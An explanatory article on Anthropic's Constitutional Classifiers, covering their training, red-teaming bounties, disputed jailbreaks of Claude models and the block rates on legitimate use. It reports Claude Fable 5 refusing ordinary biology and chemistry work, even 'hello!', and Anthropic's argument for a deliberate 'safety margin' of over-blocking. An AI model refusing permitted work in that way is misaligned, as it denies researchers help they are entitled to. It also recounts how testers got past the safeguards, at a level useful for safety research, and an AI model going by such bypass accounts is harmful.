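# Critiques and debates over Constitutional Classifiers as a jailbreak defense

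## What are Constitutional Classifiers and what do they do?

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that the AI company Anthropic places around its Claude language models. They scan users' messages and the model's replies, and stop the exchange when it appears to help with something dangerous, originally chemical or biological weapons. The name comes from the "constitution", a set of rules that Anthropic's researchers write about permitted and restricted content. The researchers have a language model generate many examples of each, then train the filters on those examples. Anthropic published the method in early 2025 and a version that needs much less computation in January 2026. Filters from the same family now protect Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026.

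### Jailbreaks and the limits of refusal training

Developers usually make a model safe by training it to refuse harmful requests. This refusal training, which Anthropic's papers call harmlessness training, works well against direct requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model so that it gives the forbidden help anyway. The model learns to refuse from examples, and no set of examples covers every way of making a request, so an attacker can keep trying versions until one falls outside the training. The model still contains the dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post that announced the method, says that researchers described such attacks more than ten years ago and that, to the company's knowledge, nobody has deployed a fully robust deep-learning model in production.

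Many jailbreaks do little harm. Anthropic aimed at the ones that could help somebody build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, partly because of its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which lets it release more capable models only if safeguards bring the risks down to an acceptable level. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper behind the post, frame the danger as uplift: help towards causing harm that a person could not have got from other available sources. Their worry is the non-expert. Such a person cannot check the science, so the answers have to be reliable. A weapon takes many steps, so the model has to help with nearly all of them, and in detail. That points to one kind of attack above all, the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most or all harmful questions in a domain. (The exact wording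 turns out to matter a good deal.)

Sharma and colleagues use a toy model to show why partial protection might be worth having. Suppose an attacker needs help with every step of a ten-step process. If only complete answers counted, and the guarded model (the one behind the filters) gave one 60% of the time, the attacker would get through ten independent steps about 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues also allow for partial answers, and still conclude that the filters could cut uplift by multiple orders of magnitude for long processes. The result depends heavily on the steps being independent, but a person stuck at step four can try again or look elsewhere. They offer the model as an illustration, and it should be treated only as one.

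### How the first system works

Building a Constitutional Classifier begins with a constitution, a list of permitted and restricted content categories written in ordinary language. In Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons example, the permitted categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the restricted categories include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the classifier would learn to flag chemistry in general and would produce many false positives, meaning harmless requests that it blocks.

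Anthropic also uses the word "constitution" for a second document, Claude's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants the model to have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 gives those values as the aim of the model's later training. A classifier constitution sorts subject matter rather than describing character, and it is used to generate training data for a separate filter. Both draw on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's older technique of training a model against written principles.

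The team then generates training data. A helpful-only model, which Anthropic has trained to help but not to refuse, writes questions in every category and then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another language model filters out any refusals. The team expands this material by translating it, paraphrasing it and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks, and it prompts a model to generate more attacks. It also adds harmless material from outside contractors to keep false positives low. If a new threat appears, the team can edit the rules, generate new data and retrain.

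This produces two filters, both language models that the team fine-tuned for the job. The input classifier checks the user's prompt, including any attempt to get around the output classifier. The output classifier checks the answer while the model is writing it, because chat products display each token (a word or a piece of one) as it is generated. A filter that waited for the finished answer would either act too late or keep every user waiting. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the stream once that estimate passes a set threshold.

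Sharma and colleagues train the output classifier by minimizing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\, p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $t_{1:T}$ is a text of $T$ tokens, and the label $y$ is 1 if the complete text is harmful and 0 if it is not. The first term is the ordinary next-token-prediction loss from language-model training, weighted by λ, which acts as a regularizer to limit overfitting to the new task. The second term sums binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong yes-or-no probability, over every prefix of the text (the first token, the first two, and so on to the end). Every prefix has the label of the whole text, so the loss is lower for a classifier that becomes confident that an answer is harmful at token 20 than for one that does so at token 200. A false alarm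 halfway through a harmless answer also increases the loss.

Since the system cannot reverse a decision to stop, the team also shifts gradually during training from each token's own score to the highest score so far, which is closer to how the filter works in use. Many harmful answers begin innocently, though, and when an opening could lead to either a harmful or a harmless answer, the loss pushes the classifier to estimate the probability that the full answer will be harmful, even though the text so far should be judged harmless.

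### The automated test

The best-known figures about Constitutional Classifiers, 86% and 4.4%, come from an automated test of a second, lighter system. Anthropic had earlier paid outsiders to attack a prototype, a practice called red teaming. No single report from them succeeded on every target question, but the prototype blocked far too much ordinary traffic for real use. For the automated test, Anthropic fine-tuned both filters from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, using a constitution that covered only chemical weapons, and used them to guard the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

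The attacks all targeted ten fixed questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues built the attacks by combining components from published jailbreaks, their own internal red teaming and automatic text transformations. They discarded any prompt that failed to draw a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, since it would fail even without a safeguard. Then they set aside 5,681 attacks whose components did not appear in the classifiers' augmented training data.

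To count as a success, an attack had to pass several checks, all run by language models. The answer could not be a refusal. It had to cover at least a quarter of the expected topics and at least two distinct harmful ones under rubric grading, which scores an answer by how many facts it shares with a helpful-only model's answer. A final grader checked that the answer addressed the original question. These requirements are fairly easy for an attacker to meet, which makes a low success rate more impressive.

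With refusal training alone, 86% of the attacks succeeded. With the classifiers added, the paper reports a success rate under 5%, and Anthropic's post, which describes 10,000 generated prompts, gives 4.4%. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions.

Neither percentage measures how often real attackers succeed. Every prompt in the set already worked on a model with no refusal training, which raises the 86%. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so no one could adapt them after a failure. And the team chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible in its jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives, which may make the guarded system look somewhat better than it is. But the gap is far too wide for these factors to explain. The filters stopped most of the attacks that got past refusal training, across a large and varied set.

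Sharma and colleagues estimate that the classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and slightly increased refusals. They also tested three versions of a filter that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only a prompt to guide it. All three needed more computing than the classifiers and caught fewer jailbreaks.

### What the second generation changed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules for models that might help with such weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the release as the first deployment under that standard and lists "real-time classifier guards" among the safeguards. More red teaming then exposed a weakness in the two-filter design. The input classifier checked only the question and the output classifier checked only the answer, so attackers got harmful exchanges through when each half looked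 innocent by itself.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then judges the answer alongside it as the answer is generated. The team needed no new training method because it ran its existing kind of input classifier over the whole conversation. Red teamers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often, but the filters used 50% more compute because a larger model had to monitor every answer.

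The next two changes were meant to reduce cost. In a cascade, a light first-stage classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a heavier second stage. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so that stage can flag exchanges more readily and use a weaker, cheaper model. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, although a threefold saving came from the newer second-stage model alone. The first stage, which had to process everything, then accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost.

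Linear probes nearly eliminate the extra computation needed to screen an exchange for harm. As a language model generates each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. A probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the computation required for Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate filter needs about 8 billion.

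Training the probe also has to account for harmful texts with harmless openings. The team averages the probe's raw score over 16 tokens to get $\bar{z}_t$ and weights the loss at each position in proportion to $\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)$, where τ sets how sharply the weighting favors high scores. Positions with low scores then add almost nothing to the loss, so the probe can rate such an opening as harmless. The probe is penalized heavily for high scores in a harmless text. The averaging keeps a single odd token from triggering the filter.

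In the production design the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score blends the two, 55% probe and 45% classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compare the costs of the designs as follows, with the older two-filter system at 100%:

| System | What it examines | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Question and answer separately | 100% |
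| Exchange classifier | Answer together with question | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | Same, with a cheap first screen | 27.8% |
| Production system | Same, with a probe as the first screen | 3.5% |

The paper's headline 40-fold saving in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the older two-filter system, the saving is closer to 29-fold, which is still large. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. But the two systems guarded different models, and the same filter adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute, so the table is a safer comparison.

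Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can shape a model's output more easily than its internal activations. The paper's measurements support the narrower claim that a probe complements an external classifier. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less with a small external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier worked better than using either alone.

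### From the papers to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners, while Fable 5 is open to everyone and has additional classifiers. Anthropic's launch announcement called these an extension of its existing classifiers. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry broadly, frontier AI development, and distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a competing one), a much wider range than the 2025 filters covered. The response to a flagged request has also changed, and on most of Anthropic's products a less capable fallback model now answers instead. At launch, the fallback was Claude Opus 4.8.

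The biology classifier is a Constitutional Classifier in the full sense. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes how the company rewrote "the classifier's constitution" to exempt benign uses, developed updated training data from it, and retrained the classifier.

The cybersecurity classifier is less closely related to the Constitutional Classifiers. According to Anthropic, a probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious cases to a trained language model, which also considers the probe's verdict in its decision, and the approach is "modeled on the constitutional classifiers". This is clearly the 2026 architecture, but Anthropic's account of the training is different and mentions no written constitution. It says the team collected exchanges that broke the rules, augmented them to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most, and added attacks from automated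 red teamers, with extra weight on long agentic tasks. In July, Anthropic published four categories of use, from prohibited to benign, that it trains the cyber classifiers to distinguish, but it did not say that it generates training examples from them. Evidence about the cyber classifier therefore bears more on the architecture than on the idea of training from written rules.

Besides using these filters, Anthropic trains Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and analyzes patterns of misuse after the fact. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this combination "defense in depth".

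That post appeared at the end of a public dispute. Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. People still disagree about whether such findings count as breaking the system, how much legitimate work the filters obstruct, and whether a filter outside the model can do what changing the model itself would.

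## Have they been broken, and what counts as a universal jailbreak?

Outsiders have broken Constitutional Classifiers several times, and Anthropic agrees that some of those attacks were universal jailbreaks. As of June 30, 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5. The dispute is mostly about how much an attack has to unlock to count as universal.

### The 2025 definition and the step model

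Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past the safeguards on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. If a non-expert gets real uplift only from such an attack, a filter that lets a few harmful answers through can still prevent most of the harm, as the ten-step example with its 0.6% chance of success illustrates.

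But the 0.6% figure assumes only one try per step. An attacker who gets three independent tries at each step has a 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% chance of passing it, and about a 52% chance of passing all ten. The fuller version in the paper's appendix is also sensitive to retries. It assumes the attacker has a 95% chance of completing a step with a full answer and a 50% chance with a half-detailed one, which works out to 77% per step with the classifiers and 95% without them. Over fifty steps, Sharma and colleagues find that the classifiers cut the chance of success by about five orders of magnitude. By the same arithmetic, three tries per step give the attacker a 54% chance with the classifiers and 99% without, a reduction of less than a factor of two.

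Nearly all of the protection in the model therefore comes from assuming that a failed step ends the project. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people could recover from some errors by asking again. But a novice often can't tell a bad answer from a good one, and may have to find out in the lab which step to retry. Retrying is also easy to notice, because someone who kept asking until all ten steps worked would fail about seven times. Anthropic can investigate and ban accounts that keep triggering the filters, though a banned person can open another.

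The tries may not be independent either. In Anthropic's first bounty, the most resistant question was jailbroken in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. If an attack doesn't work on a question, a third attempt won't help. The uplift argument is fairly strong for a real novice but much weaker for someone with enough training to spot a bad answer.

### The first bounty

That bounty ran for two months on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and estimate that the 183 who actively took part spent about 4,700 hours on it. The paper's headline figure of 3,000 hours is the low end of that estimate. Participants had to get the prototype to answer ten CBRN questions, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. An answer passed if it earned at least half the score of a helpful-only model's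 answer.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues instead required the full detail of a helpful-only model's answers, no report passed on more than five, and the best participant reached six across all their reports combined. One report at first seemed to answer all ten questions, but the team excluded it because a bug had let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier flagged the answer. Excluding it is fair when measuring the classifier, but a real attacker would benefit from a failure in any part of the system.

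Sharma and colleagues believe the top reports mostly earned points by exploiting the grading, without getting much useful help. This view has some support. On a sample of the participants' prompts, even the helpful-only model gave a passing answer only about 16% of the time, probably because participants had altered the questions so much that little of the harmful request was left. With both classifiers in place, the rate was 0.5%. But a flawed grader can err in either direction, as Sharma and colleagues concede. The full-detail result is also weaker than it looks, because the program paid out at half detail and told participants only whether they had reached that mark, so they had little reason to push further. It also comes from a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

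Anthropic's test was stricter than the definition of a universal jailbreak. An attack that gets answers to seven to nine out of ten queries might well cover the "vast majority" in the definition, but Anthropic counted an attack as universal only if it got all ten.

### The public demo of February 2025

Anthropic next put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited anyone to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Early on, a bug in the interface let people advance without beating a level. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking new models, claimed to have reached the end, but Jan Leike, who co-leads alignment research at Anthropic, attributed this to the bug. According to Anthropic's later account, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, which is consistent with Leike's explanation.

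Four entries passed on the sixth and seventh days. By the end, 339 participants had spent about 3,700 hours. Anthropic judged that one entry, from Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, used a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the attacker had to supply part of one answer and rework the attack for some of the other questions. It decided the other two were not universal, although both produced detailed answers to all eight questions.

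Anthropic argues that the demo was easier than a real attack. Participants could learn from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have patched them in normal operation. Both points are reasonable, but the advertised prizes were only $10,000 and $20,000, and participants still got past the classifiers in less than a week.

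The two entries Anthropic ruled out may also not have been much less serious. Someone with detailed answers to every question has the information, whether they used one method or eight. Universality matters more for how easily an attack spreads to people who couldn't have built it themselves.

### Counting vulnerabilities

For the next generation, Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight CBRN questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They found the following:

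| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 4 at half detail |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 at half detail |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | None at full detail |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | None at half detail |

The rate per query falls from the top of the table to the bottom, but the vulnerability counts are very small. If the exchange classifier were as weak as the last-generation system, chance would produce a gap this large in its favor about a quarter of the time, and for the production system about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old one, a gap chance would produce only about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer systems are harder to break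 than the old one, but there is almost no evidence for ranking the newer systems against each other. The campaigns also differed. The team changed the guarded model along the way, and for the last two systems it replaced half the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions to practice on.

A successful attack can also make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. This loss helps the defender, though Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers could find methods that lower accuracy less.

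The last column of the table needs careful reading because the standard changes from row to row. For the cascade, the paper reports only that no attack in the bounty got it to answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

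The production system has the best result, since nobody got it to answer all eight questions, even at half detail, in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. That is real progress, because four attacks on the previous generation did so after an average of 27 hours. But participants spent more than twice as long on the 2025 demo as on the production system, and the footnote shows that experts can succeed where a bounty has failed.

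### Fable 5 in June 2026

By the time Fable 5 launched, the main concern had shifted to cybersecurity. The classifier in question borrows the architecture of Constitutional Classifiers but may not, like them, be trained from written rules. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that an external bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn cyber requests, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. CyberScoop pointed out that Anthropic did not say whether testers had found partial jailbreaks.

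The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, got further. According to Anthropic's announcement, the institute "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief testing window. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Fable 5's system card as saying that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. In April, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. An hour of its time is clearly worth far more than an hour of the average bounty participant's, so totals like "1,000 hours" are hard to interpret. In the system card, Anthropic calls breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which seems about right.

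Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its release, and posted screenshots of supposedly useful answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had gotten the model to stop refusing, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers. It added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information that was already public. If that is accurate, Pliny got past the refusal training and the classifiers worked as intended, but the evidence is Anthropic's own review.

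The Amazon report had much larger consequences. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the company had received only verbal evidence. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. According to CNAS, the administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", and the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. The government lifted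 the controls on June 30.

Anthropic said on the day of the order that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and it tested this further while the controls were in force. In its account of the redeployment, Anthropic says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asserted that no jailbreak had occurred, according to Techzine, which also says she was the only outside expert to have read the report. Anthropic had given her the report, but she said it was not paying her. In a passage from *The Atlantic* that Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) reproduces, she calls the episode "the model working as intended" for cyberdefense. More than a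 hundred security experts, including Moussouris, asked Washington to reverse the order.

Her description of the work as ordinary defense is persuasive, but "no jailbreak" goes too far. Anthropic itself says the technique elicited behavior that its safeguards block, within a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. It also trained a new classifier that stops the technique more than 99% of the time. So the technique got past a safeguard, but its output gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. For the government, it matters more whether the same technique would have produced something worse on harder code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest models.

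Others used a different standard. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, treats the restriction on cyberattacks as simply "bypassed within days".

### Did the target move?

Anthropic has described universal jailbreaks in at least six ways:

| Source | What the jailbreak has to do |
|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, January 2025 | Work reliably on the vast majority of queries in a domain, with highly detailed answers |
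| Anthropic, February 2025 demo | Get detailed, harmful answers to all eight questions |
| Cunningham and colleagues, January 2026 | Work consistently on a majority of target queries in a domain |
| Anthropic, June 9, 2026 | Let a user interact with the model as if its safeguards were absent |
| Anthropic, June 12, 2026 | Bypass the safeguards very broadly and unblock a wide range of cyber capabilities |
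| Anthropic, June 30, 2026 | Unblock an entire class of harmful behaviors |

The basic idea of a universal jailbreak has changed little. The 2025 paper already describes universal jailbreaks as effectively turning a model into one without safeguards, so the June 9 wording did not set a stricter standard. But "a majority" is much weaker than "the vast majority", and if Cunningham and colleagues applied their own wording literally, any attack that consistently answered six of their eight questions would qualify. That could include the one vulnerability in the production system, which they don't count as universal.

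The test for a universal jailbreak changed more than the definition did. In 2025 Anthropic set a fixed list of questions and a pass mark, so an outsider could prove Anthropic wrong, and one did. The three descriptions from June 2026 include neither, so the claim of "no universal jailbreak" is harder to disprove.

The shift to cybersecurity also weakens the reason for caring about universality. The uplift argument depends on a process with many steps, but a single unknown flaw in widely used software could do great damage by itself. A jailbreak's narrowness is therefore less reassuring in cybersecurity than in chemistry.

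### Scoring severity, and who does the scoring

In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which replaces the yes-or-no question with a rating from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
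- **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum rating, which assessors may raise. They might raise it for a narrow jailbreak that uncovers a critical new flaw in widely deployed software. This discretion partly addresses the concern about narrow attacks.

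Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then, when no other tool could, would score as serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By this logic, the Amazon finding would presumably be a CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. A jailbreak's rating can also fall because another company has released a capable model with weaker safeguards. This is a sensible way to measure what one more jailbreak adds, but the total danger to software hasn't fallen.

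CNAS proposes different axes and wants US government agencies to run the assessments. One axis is "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a long conversation or extended agentic work. The CJS scale has no direct equivalent, although the UK institute had been extending its attack on Fable 5 in this direction.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the CJS scale but object to companies grading reports about their own models. They argue that a company that advertises its resistance to red teaming has a reason to play down a successful attack. They want published rubrics, appeals to independent experts and eventually a third-party clearinghouse, like the one that has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, and says companies listen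 to its findings but dispute how severe they are.

Their other complaint is secrecy. Anthropic's bounty for CBRN jailbreaks requires a nondisclosure agreement that bars participants from revealing even fixed flaws without the company's consent. Its newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no such agreement and lets researchers publish after coordinating the timing, but it doesn't pay. Some secrecy is sensible because publishing a working jailbreak for weapons questions is dangerous, but a permanent ban makes it hard for outsiders to check how Anthropic graded the reports behind its published counts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the ban already deters some capable red teamers.

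That leaves government testers as one of the few independent checks, and they may be losing access. Liz Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had let the institute test Mythos 5.

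## How much legitimate use do they block?

Anthropic's published figures for how much ordinary use its classifiers block range from about 44% to 0.036%, each accurate for the system it describes. The later filters for weapons questions almost never block the average user. Biologists and security professionals are blocked much more often, and at Claude Fable 5's launch Anthropic deliberately blocked nearly every biology question.

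### The threshold trade-off

A classifier scores each exchange, and the system blocks those that score above a cut-off chosen by the developer. Lowering the cut-off catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. To improve on both at once, the developer needs a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless text.

When Sharma and colleagues set the cut-offs for their chemical-weapons version, they allowed, for example, at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They also trained the classifier on examples from the list of permitted topics, which raised robustness by more than 40%. A classifier trained on plenty of harmless chemistry tends to score it lower, so the developer can lower the cut-off without blocking more of it.

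The right cut-off depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an exchange is harmful, $H$ the harm from letting a harmful one through, and $C$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when $pH > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If letting a harmful request through is a million times worse than blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of harm. Anthropic defends its broad filters with a similar argument. But nobody can measure the harm a biological weapon would do, and a high enough estimate would justify blocking almost anything.

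### The published rates

| System | What it guards against | Published rate | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype in the first bounty | CBRN weapons | About 44% refused | Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved CBRN version, 2025 | CBRN weapons | About 1.74% false positives | Claude.ai traffic |
| Chemical-weapons version, 2025 | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more refusals | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
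| Production system, 2026 | CBRN weapons | 0.05% flagged | Queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over a month |
| Fable 5 at launch | Cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation | Classifiers trigger in under 5% | Sessions |

These rates can't be compared to measure progress because the filters cover different subjects. A filter for chemical weapons alone has less to block than one for all four CBRN categories. The 0.38-point figure also excludes requests that the model would have refused anyway. It is based on only about 19 extra refusals, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

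Whether flags are counted per query or per session matters even more. If a filter flagged 0.05% of queries at random, about 4.9% of 100-query sessions would contain at least one flag. Both "0.05%" and "under 5%" would therefore be accurate flag rates for the same filter.

The new design probably reduced refusals by about a third, from 0.073% of production traffic with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the last-generation system to 0.05%. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look more than sevenfold. The production system flagged slightly more traffic than the two-stage cascade, which refused 0.036%. Its main advantages are lower compute use and, apparently, greater robustness.

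### Was the robust system the usable one?

The first paper's abstract reports more than 3,000 hours of red teaming and, two sentences later, the 0.38-point rise in refusals. These figures describe different systems, which a reader could easily miss. The red teamers attacked the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, and a filter that blocks that much will stop many attacks simply by being indiscriminate.

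Sharma and colleagues tested the improved CBRN version, with its 1.74% rate, on a sample of the prompts from that bounty, and it let fewer attacks through than the prototype had. But the paper acknowledges that participants had written those prompts against the prototype and had no chance to adapt them. So the objection was fair in January 2025, when Anthropic had not shown that any single system could both withstand months of human attack and rarely block ordinary users.

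Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper answers most of this question. They measured a 0.05% refusal rate in a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the result. Red teamers had found only one high-risk vulnerability in that same production system. Cunningham and colleagues also write that the 2025 system's refusal rate and compute requirements had "limited the deployment viability" of a design that the 2025 paper had called viable.

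The 2026 paper does not report a false-positive rate for scientists. It mentions that the probe, which supplies 55% of the final score, flagged harmless scientific requests more often, but it does not give the size of the difference.

### Why most flags are mistakes

Harmful requests are so rare that even a very accurate filter will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that ten conversations in a million are harmful and the filter flags 0.38% of all conversations, or 3,800. Even if it catches all ten harmful conversations, the other 3,790 flags, or 99.7%, are false positives. At a flag rate of 0.05%, 490 of the 500 flags would still be wrong. For half the flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only ten of the nearly one million harmless conversations.

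A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a user, and a company that banned people after one flag would mostly ban innocent people. This is also a reason to fall back to another model rather than refuse, because the user still gets an answer.

### Who gets blocked

The average block rate can be low even if the filter often blocks a small group. If 1% of conversations involved advanced chemistry and the filter blocked a quarter of them, the overall rate would rise by only 0.25 percentage points.

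Sharma and colleagues report in the first paper's appendix that they tested the classifiers on 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat. Claude refused 3.6% by itself, and the chemical-weapons classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38-point average. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05% on the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. These results suggest that the filter is most likely to stop the people who could get the most from a strong scientific model.

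Sharma and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult chemistry and expect larger classifiers to do better. Larger classifiers did make fewer of these mistakes at equal robustness, but the comparison fixed robustness at only 20%, so it gives little idea of how they would perform at the level a deployed filter needs.

### Biology on Fable 5

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic said its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), published in The Register, collects users' complaints. Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the classifier switched him to Claude Opus 4.8 in essentially every session, including one where he had typed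 only "hello!". The immunologist Derya Unutmaz found that it flagged the word "cancer". Another user couldn't get help editing a résumé for a job in application security.

IT之家's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026) reports on The Verge's own tests, in which Fable 5 would not describe a cell membrane or explain mitochondria, hay fever or how asthma drugs work. Opus 4.8 answered nearly all the questions in full. Fable 5 was less restrictive about chemistry, and briefly described TNT without explaining how to make it.

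The filter also blocked people who weren't asking about biology. Rob Patro develops salmon, a widely used program for measuring gene activity from RNA-sequencing data, and wanted to rewrite it in another programming language. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes how Fable 5 immediately rejected his detailed plan and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8. He had already ported several of his lab's other programs, mostly with Opus, so the fallback gave him nothing new.

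### The "safety margin" defense

Anthropic had meant to block most of this. In its June 30 post on cybersecurity, Anthropic explains that it sets classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, which it calls a "safety margin". The margin reduces the number of harmful requests that get through. It also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, since an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that was probably safe anyway. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier launch.

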